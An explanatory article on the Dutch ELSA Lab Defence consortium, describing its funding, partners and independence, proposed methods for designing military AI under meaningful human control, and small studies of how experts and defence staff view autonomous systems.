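# ELSA Lab Defence: the Dutch research consortium on responsible military AI

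## How the lab was founded, who takes part and who pays

ELSA Lab Defence is a Dutch research consortium that studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, leads it. Other participants include universities, a law institute, the Ministry of Defence and the Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA), which trains Dutch officers. The consortium won public research funding in January 2022 and started work that September.

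The lab's central question is how the ministry can stay competitive and at the front of military innovation while respecting ethical, legal and social values, according to *The Defence ELSA Lab* (2022) by the Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private partnership that promotes AI in the country. The coalition wrote that it was unclear which AI systems were acceptable in defence, and under what conditions. The armed forces might therefore use too many systems in too many situations without thinking through the consequences, or avoid useful systems out of ignorance or fear.

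ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects. Researchers study these aspects of a technology while engineers are still developing it. Military AI here means AI that armed forces use for any purpose. Security Delta's *Two ELSA Labs on 'Human-Centered AI for an Inclusive Society'* (2022) gives examples from the Dutch ministry, including logistics, predictive maintenance and unmanned systems. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

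Meaningful human control is harder to define. Roughly, it requires that people can understand and influence an AI system well enough to answer for what it does. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) emphasises people's ability to intervene or switch a system off promptly, with a degree of control that suits the situation. *Meaningful human command* (2023) treats the term as contentious because so much depends on what "meaningful" and "control" mean, and raises the question of whether anyone can control operations that move faster than human thought.

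### The ELSA Lab model

ELSA research began in the life sciences. The coalition's position paper, *ELSA Labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI* (2022), traces it to the Human Genome Project of the 1990s, whose researchers felt a need to include societal questions in their biological work. *What's Economics Got to Do with It?* (Ryan and Blok, 2025) dates the European version to 1994, when it became part of the European Union's Fourth Framework Programme for research. ELSA researchers work closely with the scientists, try to spot problems early, involve the public and combine disciplines.

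Critics said the earlier programmes achieved little and were too friendly to the technology. Van Houdt's *ELSA 2.0*, written for a Dutch ELSA Lab on public safety, reports the charge that they had little or no influence on policy. On the second complaint, the coalition's position paper cites researchers who found that funders added ELSA work to innovation programmes they had already defined, partly to gain legitimacy. It also repeats a warning that ELSA researchers could become "handmaidens" of new technologies. The two complaints are hard to address together, because the obvious way to gain influence is to work closely with developers, which also makes it easy to lose critical distance.

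The Dutch answer is the ELSA Lab, a consortium that works on these aspects of AI in one field. It brings together a "quadruple helix" of government, business, researchers and the public, and is supposed to do so from the start of development, when a design can still change. *ELSA Labs for responsible AI* presents the model as a bridge between methods that change designs but overlook questions of power, and methods that produce good discussions but few design changes. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE*, from an AI centre on the Delft university campus, gives the seven criteria for recognition. An ELSA Lab must:

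1. work on a challenge that society has formulated, such as health care or security;
2. document its findings with all stakeholders, validate them scientifically where possible and share them;
3. develop solutions with an established design method and test them in repeated rounds in practice;
4. concentrate on human-centred solutions that use AI and a lot of data;
5. give all four parts of the quadruple helix an active role in managing the work;
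6. communicate openly and hold a dialogue with society;
7. take responsibility for scaling solutions up and transferring them to society.

The third and seventh criteria address the complaint about lack of effect fairly directly. The criteria address the complaint about bias less well, since the fourth already assumes that the solution will contain AI. Van Houdt's lab added its own safeguard, a "zero option" under which every case study must seriously consider using no AI. The coalition also concedes in its position paper that public participation is difficult, because the citizens who turn up tend to be those with the time and interest, and a useful debate about AI requires some basic knowledge.

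The ELSA Lab model also came without a finished method. Ivana Akrum, a TNO researcher in the defence lab, attended the first national congress of ELSA Labs in December 2022. In a 2023 blog post for the ethics centre 4TU.Ethics, *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway*, Akrum recalled that every lab wanted to develop an "ELSA methodology" but nobody seemed to know what one would look like. Three years later, Ryan and Blok still found little methodological grounding for ELSA work, although they pointed to several recent attempts to provide it.

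### The grant

According to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI* (2023), Dutch universities launched a joint programme on the digital society in 2016 but could not raise money to sustain it. The coalition, founded in 2019, took up the idea, and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) then opened a call for proposals on human-centred AI. The call was part of the Dutch Research Agenda (NWA), an NWO programme that funds research on questions from society. Five ministries, including the Ministry of Defence, initiated the call, according to the coalition's announcement of the awards. Security Delta, a security network in The Hague, had helped bring the defence consortium together before it applied, with support from the city government.

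An independent NWO committee assessed the proposals. On 28 January 2022 NWO announced five winners, which together received just over 10.9 million euros, according to CWI's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022). The other four labs work on public safety, the media, food and health. Leiden University (2022) put the amount at 2.1 million euros per project, while Ryan and Blok give 2.2 million euros per lab, with about 20 researchers in each. Both figures are probably roundings of 2.18 million, an equal share of the total.

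The sources disagree about when the lab started and how long its funding lasts. The coalition's announcement gives five to six years for all five projects, while Leiden University's news item gives five years, starting in 2022. Leiden's project page, *ELSA Lab Defence*, gives both "4-year" and the dates 2022 to 2027. Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched* dates the kick-off to September 2022, but the Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives June 2023, perhaps because the institute's own part began later. A four-year project that started in September 2022 would have ended in September 2026, but the lab is still running according to Leiden's dates.

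The lab seems to have stayed active well after its launch. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024) describes quarterly general assemblies and research at several sites, including the Defence Helicopter Command in Gilze-Rijen and a TNO laboratory in Soesterberg. In *ELSA Labs Magazine 3* (Plantinga, Aarts and colleagues, 2025), each lab had space to present itself and its partners. NWO has also kept funding ELSA Labs. In March 2025, the University of Groningen announced a grant for a new one for technical industry (University of Groningen, 2025).

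### The partners

The award announcement names TNO and eight partners. The coalition's publications and the Asser Institute (2022) describe the following division of work.

| Partner | Part in the lab |
|---|---|
| TNO | Leads and coordinates the project; technical expertise |
| Delft University of Technology | Ethics |
| Leiden University | Law |
| Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague | Law; applies the lab's method to cases and tests it through exercises, simulations and training |
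| The Hague University of Applied Sciences | Societal aspects, including a yearly public opinion survey |
| NLDA | Technical expertise |
| Ministry of Defence | Advisory board; knowledge of the field |
| The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank | Advisory board; knowledge of the field |
| Security Delta | Advisory board; spreads results and finds contacts among smaller companies |

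Some lists of participants also include NATO and Tilburg University. Security Delta counts NATO among the "involved parties", and HCSS's *ELSA Lab Defence* mentions active cooperation with the alliance, but the award announcement does not list it as a partner. The coalition's 2023 magazine describes NATO as an organisation with which the lab hopes to exchange good practice. The same magazine includes Tilburg in one list of consortium members but not in another. An HCSS vacancy notice advertised a doctoral position within the lab, offered jointly by Tilburg and NLDA. Tilburg therefore seems to have joined through a single research project, which probably explains the inconsistency.

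The consortium is unbalanced by the coalition's fifth criterion. It has many researchers and a ministry, but none of its nine named partners is an individual company or a citizens' organisation. By contrast, the public safety lab listed Google, Nokia and a Rotterdam housing association, and the health lab listed regional patients' organisations. The public takes part in the defence lab mainly by answering surveys and joining workshops and events. The coalition said in 2022 that the lab would invite defence companies onto its advisory council.

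Several members also do related research under other grants, so a publication by a member is not necessarily a product of the lab. For example, Berenice Boutin, who leads the Asser Institute's contribution, and two colleagues won a separate four-year NWO grant in 2019 for a project on lawful and ethical military AI (ACIL, *Responsible use of AI technologies in the military context*, 2019). Boutin also said in 2022 that the lab would build on the institute's existing DILEMA project.

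### Work lines and use cases

The consortium has three lines of work: developing a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI in its context, studying how citizens and defence personnel see such systems, and monitoring technological, military and social developments that could change those views. For the method, researchers adapt existing approaches such as value-sensitive design, which turns values into norms and then into design requirements, and human-machine teaming, which divides a task between people and AI systems that adjust to each other.

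Akrum's 2023 post lists three use cases. The first is an early warning system against cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to influence what people believe and how they decide, for instance through disinformation. The holder of the doctoral position at Tilburg and NLDA was to work in this area, looking for patterns and networks in publicly available data with algorithms whose results people can follow. The other two use cases are autonomous robots, which Akrum specifies as non-lethal, and decision-support systems, which advise the people who decide.

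None of these is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets by itself. Such weapons dominate public debate about meaningful human control. That makes the lab's cases easier to study with soldiers and civilians, but the results will not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Even so, advice from a decision-support system can still lead to the use of force.

### An independent adviser with the ministry at the table

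The founders wanted to create a lasting institution as well as a method. In 2022 the coalition wrote that the lab "will become an independent advisory agency" on military systems that use AI. It would tailor its advice to each case, because the technology keeps changing and whether its use is acceptable depends on context. The Asser Institute's task includes a platform for this project-based advice. The founding announcements don't specify who would appoint and pay the advisers, or whether the ministry would have to publish their advice or respond to it.

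Keeping the lab independent of the ministry is difficult because the ministry helped to initiate the funding call, belongs to the consortium and is the main intended user of the results. The ministry also sits on the advisory board, and according to the coalition's 2023 magazine, the lab succeeds if its solutions work and the board "accepts them into practice". HCSS also has a double role, since its research director, Tim Sweijs, sits on the board and was to help lead the doctoral project on cognitive warfare.

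TNO has its own ties to defence. It describes its staff as "the allies of military and security professionals" in *Defence, Safety & Security*, and its *World-class ballistics research* names the ministry as a customer.

Several things help to counterbalance the ministry's influence. NWO awarded the money after an outside assessment, so the ministry did not simply commission the research, and several partners are universities or institutes with their own academic standards. The lab's data policy is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", but in defence it matters a good deal who decides what is necessary. Emile Aarts told the Netherlands AI Coalition that the ministries involved were "genuinely acting as equal partners" and not trying to control everything, though he led the coalition's work on human-centric AI and helped to build the programme he was describing.

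Research on the United States gives some reason for caution about military funding of AI research. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) analyses the US Department of Defense's calls for basic research and concludes that military funders and AI researchers shape the research agenda together, which it calls "mutual enlistment". The comparison is only partial, because the US department issues its own calls, while in the Netherlands a research council stands between the ministry and the researchers. The paper's argument is also about incentives, and does not show that the Dutch ministry has steered any of the lab's findings.

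*From AI ethics principles to practices* proposes another arrangement, using the British defence ministry's principles as an example. In it, an independent ethics board with members from several groups interprets the principles, derives requirements from them and sets the criteria for balancing them against each other. The Dutch lab has so far asked its board to advise the researchers and judge whether their results are usable. That is sensible for a research project that needs access to military bases and staff. An agency that might have to tell the ministry not to field a system would need more distance from it. The lab's central question also assumes that the ministry should stay at the front of military innovation, which does not make such advice easy. Published advice against a system the ministry wanted would be the clearest sign that the agency had become independent.

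## Methods for designing military AI under human control

In 2023 Ivana Akrum published a first draft of the "ELSA methodology" that the labs were looking for. Researchers at TNO, NLDA and the Ministry of Defence have proposed related approaches, mostly without crediting the lab. All of these proposals for building responsible military AI are conceptual. They rest on arguments and invented scenarios, which can't show that the proposals work.

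### From values to design requirements

In the post for 4TU.Ethics, Akrum drafted a method that covers research, development and deployment. Akrum wrote as a member of the NWA-funded lab but presented the method as a personal first attempt, so it is not one that the consortium has adopted.

A hypothetical unarmed robot that patrols the fence of a military base, next to a public road, can illustrate the steps. The details about the robot do not come from Akrum.

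1. The team identifies the values at stake, using existing rules, interviews, workshops and observation. Akrum suggests safety, security and freedom as likely values for the defence lab. For the robot, the team would need to speak to the guards and to people who use the road.
2. The team applies value-sensitive design to these values. Freedom might lead to the norm that the robot does not track people who stay outside the fence. The requirement could be software that blurs their faces and deletes the images after a day.
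3. The team assesses the design's hard and soft impacts. Hard impacts are measurable and have a direct cause, such as collisions or false alarms. Soft impacts are qualitative and harder to trace, such as residents avoiding the road because they feel watched.
4. The team redesigns the system. It might change the robot's route or point the camera away from the road.
5. Engineers build the robot and the base starts using it, while everyone involved stays in contact. If the blurring software slows down the alarm, the engineers should discuss this with the designers before they remove it.
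6. The team regularly checks whether people's values have changed. After an attack on the base, the commander might want to keep the images for a month, and the cycle would start again.

Akrum stresses that there is no single correct way to turn a value into a requirement. The team should therefore record its choices and reasons so that others can review them. In the example, an outsider could see why the team chose one day rather than one month. But the record would not settle who decides when security and freedom conflict. Akrum wants the process to be inclusive without inviting everyone, but gives no rule for choosing the participants. The draft also has no explicit point at which the team can decide not to build the robot, whereas the ELSA Lab on public safety has a "zero option".

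### Control before and after activation

The hardest questions about human control do not arise with an unarmed robot. Jurriaan van Diggelen, Karel van den Bosch, Mark Neerincx and Marc Steen address them in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They start from a strict division of labour in which only people make moral decisions. They count a decision as moral if it affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy or equality, even if the effect comes later in a chain of decisions. This includes much more than the decision to fire. For instance, choosing which neighbourhood a drone will watch affects privacy at once and may affect who gets attacked later.

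The paper looks beyond the moment of firing partly for this reason, and partly because people need time, information and an understanding of the situation to decide well. Somebody has to create those conditions in advance. The paper distinguishes real-time control, which people exercise as a problem occurs or shortly before, from prior control, which they exercise earlier. Several people may share control over a long period. This makes control hard to verify, since it depends on how people, technology and circumstances interact. Inspectors can't confirm human control by examining the machine alone, as they could when checking a weapon for a banned chemical.

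The authors discuss several design solutions:

- Commanders or lawmakers can restrict where a machine operates, for example by allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in cities.
- Designers can improve the teamwork between people and machines. In a "mixed control" pattern, the machine does the work that raises no moral questions, and a person takes over on noticing that a moral decision is needed.
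- Engineers can build some moral reasoning into the machine. The authors consider this technology immature, but see a use for machines that recognise a morally sensitive situation and leave the decision to a person.

The mixed pattern depends on a person noticing the problem after the machine has been doing most of the work, which people are often bad at. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), cites research on the "automation conundrum": the better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they have to. A machine that warns its operator would help, but it would then be determining which situations need a moral decision, and a missed warning could lead to deaths. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, in *Human control of AI systems* (2024), add that systems based on foundation models, which developers train on vast datasets for general use, don't always respond in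 the same way. This makes it harder to settle in advance which tasks a machine can safely do alone.

Van Diggelen's summary of the 2023 paper names no funder and does not mention the lab. It is unclear who funded Schraagen's chapter. TNO lists the chapter among its publications, but that alone does not connect it to the lab's grant.

Schraagen develops the idea of prior control further with the term "bounded autonomy", modelled on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason within a simplified model of the world because the real one is too complex. According to Schraagen, machines are likewise autonomous only within simplified conditions. "Platform autonomy" is a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets on its own. "Mission autonomy" is the capacity to decide what the weapon should do and within which limits, and it remains with people, sometimes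 hundreds of them.

The Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends ships against incoming threats, shows how this works. Operators set limits for a target's speed and angle of approach and switch the system on. It then finds and fires at anything within those limits, though operators can still disable it. Engineers developed it in the 1970s without AI, so a weapon can be autonomous in this sense without being intelligent. Much depends on the limits people choose beforehand, because the system will also destroy a friendly object that matches them.

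Eggert, a contributor to the same book, objects that control before activation "hardly shows that no human control is required" afterwards. People may program a weapon to attack enemy fighters, but the weapon still picks the individual, and people may not know why it chose that person. Schraagen accepts that people should be able to intervene in many systems, but thinks that if a weapon behaves in ways its constraints did not allow for, testers should have discovered this and commanders should not use the weapon.

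That reply relies heavily on testing, which Schraagen calls difficult elsewhere in the chapter. Test conditions may not resemble the battlefield, and it is unclear how many scenarios are enough. A commander may have to decide on "fundamentally incomplete knowledge". Bounded autonomy therefore works well for a naval gun that shoots at missiles over open water, but it is less reassuring for a weapon that looks for people in a city, where testers can foresee much less.

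### A feedback loop from policy to operation

In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (2024), Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, including Van Diggelen and Neerincx, propose connecting decisions made at different times through four linked loops: governance, design, development and operation. They cite the lab's website and expect research by the Dutch ELSA Labs to add to their list of methods, but they name no funder and do not present the chapter as the lab's work.

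The loops are supposed to meet two conditions from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. "Tracing" requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and use.

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional base in a city. For months, attackers have driven at the gate in car bombs disguised as ordinary traffic, and the guards have had very little time to react. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. Once a guard gives the order, the guns can fire automatically within a set zone. They may hit bystanders or base staff, and the guard may misidentify a car.

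In the governance loop, reviewers check the weapon against existing rules before anyone uses it. The design team then divides the tasks between guard and machine, and specifies the guard's screen and what happens when the system fails. In the development loop, engineers build and test the system while the organisation trains its users. Engineers should not settle moral questions on their own, so they need a way to report requirements they can't meet. In the operation loop, the commander decides whether to deploy the guns and configures them for the location, and staff monitor incidents.

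Feedback also goes the other way. An incident at the gate could lead to more training, a new design or even a change in the ethical guidelines. If the commander decides not to deploy the guns, the organisation has to reconsider the design. A refusal therefore has a recognised consequence in this method, which it lacks in Akrum's draft.

The chapter lists fifteen methods and functions for putting the loops into practice. Eleven act more than a day before the behaviour they are meant to control. These include restricting where a system may be used, selecting training data and fencing off the machine's workplace. Only two, remote takeover by an operator and adjusting the level of automation, work within ten seconds. If the list is representative, most of the available control comes well before an attack.

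*Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025), which comes from outside the Dutch group, supports this emphasis. It explains that engineers may know little about international humanitarian law, while lawyers may not know how the technology works or which standards guide its early development. Linked loops would at least force engineers and lawyers to exchange information.

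Heijnen and colleagues leave out the most important details of their example, namely how many misidentified cars would be enough reason to switch off the guns and who could order this against the commander's wishes. They acknowledge that no method guarantees ethical behaviour, that outside participants may lack time and money or fear being co-opted, and that people struggle to put their values into words. They want to involve "unaccustomed" groups such as citizens in a mission area. In their scenario, these would include the drivers and neighbours most at risk from the guns, but it is hard to see how a base under attack would consult them.

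### The MARC framework

Heijnen and colleagues say that each system needs its own solution for its context. Meerveld, Peperkamp, Postma and Lindelauf, a group with close ties to the Dutch armed forces, have tried to describe those contexts systematically. They introduced the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework in *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025). Meerveld and Lindelauf explain it in *Context is Everything* (2025), a policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a Dutch government initiative.

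The framework places an operation on three dimensions:

- the domain, which is land, sea, air, space or cyberspace;
- the type of operation, which is offensive or defensive, and kinetic (using physical force) or non-kinetic, with service and support as a fifth type;
- the phase of conflict, which is peace, the "grey zone" of hostile acts below the threshold of war, or high-intensity warfare.

Five domains, five types and three phases give 75 contexts. For example, Meerveld and Lindelauf consider software that defends an electricity grid against intruders. They place it in cyberspace, as a defensive non-kinetic operation in the grey zone. People can't approve every action at the speed of such an attack, so they have to make sure beforehand that the software acts predictably and keeps a record they can check. It must also avoid cutting off civilians or escalating the conflict, and the military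 should work openly with civilian agencies. For weapons in high-intensity combat, Meerveld and Lindelauf write that ethical and legal standards demand "full human control".

This second requirement is hard to reconcile with Schraagen's chapter. Schraagen argues that asking an operator to approve or stop each action under extreme time pressure is far from meaningful control, and accepts automatic defences such as the Goalkeeper. So two Dutch accounts that both stress context can reach different conclusions about the same kind of weapon.

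Meerveld and Lindelauf also compare what transparency requires at sea and in space.

| | Underwater vehicle identifying threats | Satellite avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Noisy and uncertain | More predictable, because orbits follow known mechanics |
| Time to decide | Often immediate | Usually hours or days |
| Possible cost of an error | Lost lives or equipment, escalation | A lost satellite and more debris |
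| What transparency requires | Confidence levels, fail-safes and explanations that operators can use at once | Traceable calculations, validated models and audits before and after the mission |

The comparison is good evidence against using a single checklist for transparency. It is weaker evidence that MARC has the right dimensions, because time pressure and noisy data explain most of the difference, and neither is a dimension of the framework. MARC also has no dimension for the presence of civilians, which van Diggelen lists among the factors that matter for moral decisions in war. Guns at a city gate and the same guns at a remote desert depot could therefore fall into the same one of the 75 contexts, even though they would need very different safeguards.

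The paper concedes that many missions cross the framework's boundaries, and suggests combining contexts for them. It also calls the framework "non-deterministic", meaning that placing an operation in it does not automatically produce a list of requirements. To work out the requirements, it recommends structured discussions among soldiers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers, who would add their conclusions to an online database. Records of past AI failures would help refine these conclusions. MARC is therefore more a way to organise ethical advice than a standard, and its value will depend on what people contribute.

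Meerveld, an air force lieutenant colonel, coordinates the ministry's data science centre, and Lindelauf, a professor at NLDA, leads it. They know the intended users well, but they are not outside critics. The British foreign ministry funded the series that includes the policy note. Tilburg University's record of the journal article lists no funder, and neither the note nor the record mentions the lab.

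### Is meaningful human control too vague to enforce?

In all these approaches, the right form of control depends on the context. An obvious objection is that this lets armed forces define control to suit the system they already have. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes meaningful human control as more of a philosophy than "a specific, actionable theory". According to *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, because "meaningful" is vague, states and organisations have proposed standards ranging from direct human oversight to control through programming.

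Official texts often leave the same gap. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025) quotes a US directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" and an international blueprint calling for "appropriate levels of human control". An inspector could not tell from either phrase which level is too low.

The Dutch researchers have a reasonable reply to part of this objection. Heijnen and colleagues argue that their method makes the ethical, legal and societal aspects of a system "explicit, comparable, and auditable". People would have to write down their goals, values and responsibilities for a particular system, and others could then check whether they kept to them. Schraagen, following the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, adds that meaningful human control should at least respect the existing rules on distinguishing fighters from civilians, proportionate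 force and precautions. Schraagen also warns that a very strict definition could do harm. If an operator always had to know the full situation and be able to stop an attack, armies would have to give up many precision-guided weapons, and more civilians might die.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reports a consensus that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should have accurate information, be able to intervene in time and be accountable for the result. It also finds that concrete guidance for applying these principles is still lacking.

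An auditor, however, can only check whether the team at the gate followed its own requirements, not whether those requirements were strict enough. Someone outside the project would have to set standards for that, such as a maximum error rate in realistic tests or a named person with the power to switch off the guns. These standards could still differ between a city and a desert. The claim that control depends on context is convincing, but it doesn't mean that a system's user should decide what the context requires.

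Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that people need to say what human control is for before they can decide how to organise it, and identifies five common purposes. If the purpose is safety, a well-tested automatic gun at the gate might serve it better than an exhausted guard. If it is responsibility, someone identifiable must answer for each use. If it is human dignity, a person may have to make every decision to kill. A designer who says only that control must be "meaningful" can switch between these purposes whenever one becomes inconvenient.

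*Meaningful human command* proposes replacing the term "control" with "command". It defines control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and describes this as in tension with the benefits of autonomy. Van Diggelen's definition of control is already broader, because it includes decisions people make long before an attack. Even if the term changed, it would still be necessary to specify who decides what, and when.

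### Can it be irresponsible not to use AI?

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues argue that the debate on military AI has focused too much on its risks, and on lethal autonomous weapons in particular. AI could support every step of military decision-making, and they think a fair assessment should weigh the strengths and weaknesses of both people and machines. For example, they suggest that AI could speed up decisions under pressure and help detect fatigue from brain signals during training. If an available system would prevent mistakes that tired or biased people make, rejecting it also harms people. Tilburg University's record of the article lists no funder and no connection with the lab.

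The argument is sound if the AI actually improves decisions in war. Schraagen quotes Lindsay, another contributor to the 2024 book, who writes that "War destroys the conditions that make AI viable", because AI needs a lot of data and stable judgements. Schraagen uses this against people who fear killer robots, but it is an equally strong objection to people who expect great benefits. AI has improved considerably since then, which weakens any general claim about what it can't do, but a particular system still has to be tested against an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

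A further, practical objection is that telling armed forces that delay is irresponsible could lead them to cut short the consultation and testing that the Dutch design methods require. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes armed forces that want to deploy AI quickly and keep their promises about responsible use, but lack staff who understand the technology.

Schraagen takes a standard from the engineer Mary Cummings that would make the argument easier to judge. Cummings wants weapons that attack moving or newly discovered targets to be rigorously tested to show that they perform better than people would in similar circumstances. For decision support, this would mean comparing staff who use the AI with staff who don't, under realistic pressure. If the AI group clearly did better, including in the cases where the AI was wrong, the ministry would have to justify leaving the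 system unused. Until such a test is done, the ministry can responsibly decide not to use the system yet.

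## What studies with soldiers and citizens have found

The Dutch design methods depend on assumptions about people, for example that operators will notice a moral problem, feel responsible for it and have time to act. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions, but in small studies with hardly any soldiers. Defence staff and citizens have answered larger surveys about weapons that few of them have seen. No source credits the lab with any of this work. The closest link is Jurriaan van Diggelen, who co-wrote both studies on human control and whom the Netherlands AI Coalition lists as TNO's participant in the lab.

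### The triage experiment

In November 2020, more than a year before the lab won its grant, seven health professionals in the Netherlands sorted patients in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues chose triage for *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) because a shortage of beds forces people to make moral choices under time pressure. They expected the results to matter in other morally sensitive fields, but no soldiers took part.

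The participants sent each patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. Waiting patients got sicker, so slow decisions also did harm. The participants did one round alone, then worked with software in three different team designs.

| Team design | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Gives advice and estimates survival chances | Makes every decision |
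| Dynamic task allocation | Handles routine patients and passes on moral dilemmas | Decides the dilemmas and can change who handles which patient |
| Supervised autonomy | Makes every decision, using priorities the person set beforehand | Watches, and can change the priorities only afterwards |

Supervised autonomy is a simple form of prior control. Participants first answered four questions about whether a patient's age, profession, gender and family situation should affect their priority. The software gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones, then added or subtracted a quarter point for each priority the participant had set. Patients needed 2.5 points for intensive care and 1.5 for a ward bed. If a participant favoured parents and people under 60, a 45-year-old parent with average symptoms would score 2.5 and go to intensive care, while a childless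 70-year-old with the same symptoms would score 1.5 and go to the ward.

The researchers asked the participants to think aloud while they worked and interviewed them after each round. All seven found supervised autonomy uncomfortable, and six ranked it last. Some agreed that the software was following their priorities, but none of them felt that setting those priorities gave them control. With task allocation, they liked being able to overrule the software but had trouble keeping track of the whole situation, because it could fill the last bed while they were still thinking. They felt most in control with decision support. The paper gives different figures in different places for how many preferred this design: three, five and all seven.

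This raises a concern about approaches that rely heavily on decisions made before a system starts, because people who don't feel responsible for what the machine then does may not supervise it properly. Van der Waa and colleagues propose to measure whether people feel in control, whether the team's behaviour follows ethical guidelines, and whether it matches the person's own moral values. The experiment concentrated on the feeling of control, so it does not show that supervised autonomy led to worse triage.

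The feeling of control can also be misleading, as the professionals felt most in control in the design where they deferred to people who knew less than they did. Many participants changed their minds when the decision-support software disagreed with them. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from ten non-experts who had judged the patients without any shortage of beds. The researchers saw signs of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The software offered explanations to prevent this, but participants rarely had time to read them. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

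A study with seven participants can reveal problems like these, but it is too small to rank the designs. Everyone also used the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their opinions. The participants found the simulation fairly realistic, scoring both the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100.

### What experts mean by human control

Between March and May 2024, van Diggelen and two colleagues interviewed twelve experts from the Netherlands and Australia for *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*. Four of the experts worked in human factors (the study of how people use technology), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and only one in the military. The researchers work at TNO, the University of New South Wales in Canberra and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Their article does not mention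 the lab.

The researchers used repertory grids, an interview method from psychology that brings out the distinctions people make without giving them a list to choose from. The interviewer presents three examples and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. In a practice round with animals, an expert might say that a cat and a dog make suitable pets but an elephant doesn't. The interviewer keeps presenting sets of three until the expert can't think of any new distinctions. Finally, the expert rates every example on each distinction from 1 to 5.

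The real examples were eight systems, some of them fictional:

- a car;
- a remotely piloted Reaper drone;
- a drone that searches for enemy radars and crashes into them;
- a mini drone that recognises a person's face and kills that person;
- a robot that follows written instructions;
- a humanoid teammate like the one in *Terminator*;
- a computer virus that attacks nuclear centrifuges;
- an agent that spreads disinformation on social media.

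The experts produced 156 distinctions. The researchers grouped 111 of them by hand into 17 common ones, including the six below. The last column gives the standard deviation of the ratings, averaged over the eight systems, so a higher number means more disagreement.

| Distinction | Times mentioned | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high autonomy | 16 | 1.3 |
| Non-kinetic or kinetic effects | 14 | 1.0 |
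| Continuous control or "set and forget" | 12 | 0.7 |
| Virtual or physical system | 11 | 0.6 |
| Hard or easy to trust | 7 | 1.4 |
| Part of the team or not | 3 | 2.1 |

Autonomy came up most often, but the experts disagreed quite strongly about which systems had it. They agreed much more on when people exercise control. A requirement that specifies the moment of control may therefore be easier for different professions to understand than one that refers to a "highly autonomous" system. The figures for the less common distinctions are uncertain because they rest on only a few ratings.

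For each pair of experts, the researchers also divided the number of distinctions both had named by the number that at least one had named. The average was 0.18, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two experts who each named ten distinctions and had three in common would score about the same. No distinction appeared on all twelve lists. It is unclear whether this overlap is unusually low, because there are no comparable figures from other fields. A different grouping would also have changed the result.

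On average, the experts rated the disinformation agent as the most morally wrong of the eight systems, ahead of the mini drone that kills people. They objected that it targets large numbers of citizens, has unpredictable effects and interferes with how people think. Opinions varied widely, partly because the experts wanted to know more about how each system would be tested and used. The result is relevant to the lab because cognitive warfare is one of its use cases, though for defence and not attack.

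The researchers used the common distinctions to map how design choices affect each other. For example, a covert mission has to limit radio contact, which requires more autonomy and so changes how much the operator needs to know about the situation. The article reports no test of whether the map helps designers preserve human control.

In 2021 van der Waa and colleagues knew of few, if any, practical methods for measuring human control. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control, but gives neither the method nor any results. A good test would have to record what people do as well as how they feel, because participants in the triage study felt in control while following advice from non-experts.

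### Attitudes in the Dutch defence ministry

The lab planned to track the attitudes of the Dutch public and defence personnel over time, but it does not seem to have published any results. Berenice Boutin's separate DILEMA project invited the public to fill in a survey on principles and values for military AI, according to the Asser Institute. Open invitations like this tend to attract people who already care about the subject.

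The best Dutch starting point is a Delft master's thesis that predates the lab. In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) surveyed staff of the Ministry of Defence. The Royal Netherlands Army supported the research by posting Verdiesen to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Each respondent read one of three versions of a story in which an armed drone is protecting a convoy near Mosul, Iraq, when a car approaches at high speed. The car contains four people with what look like weapons, and the driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children playing near the road. In one version a person operates the drone, in another it is autonomous, and in the third the autonomous drone is also described as weighing its options and deciding to attack.

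In Verdiesen's survey, respondents attributed more agency to an autonomous drone than to one with a human operator, even when the story did not describe the drone weighing its options. The survey measured perceived agency with four items: thought, setting goals, achieving goals and free will. Verdiesen had expected military staff to see an autonomous weapon as a tool without a mind of its own.

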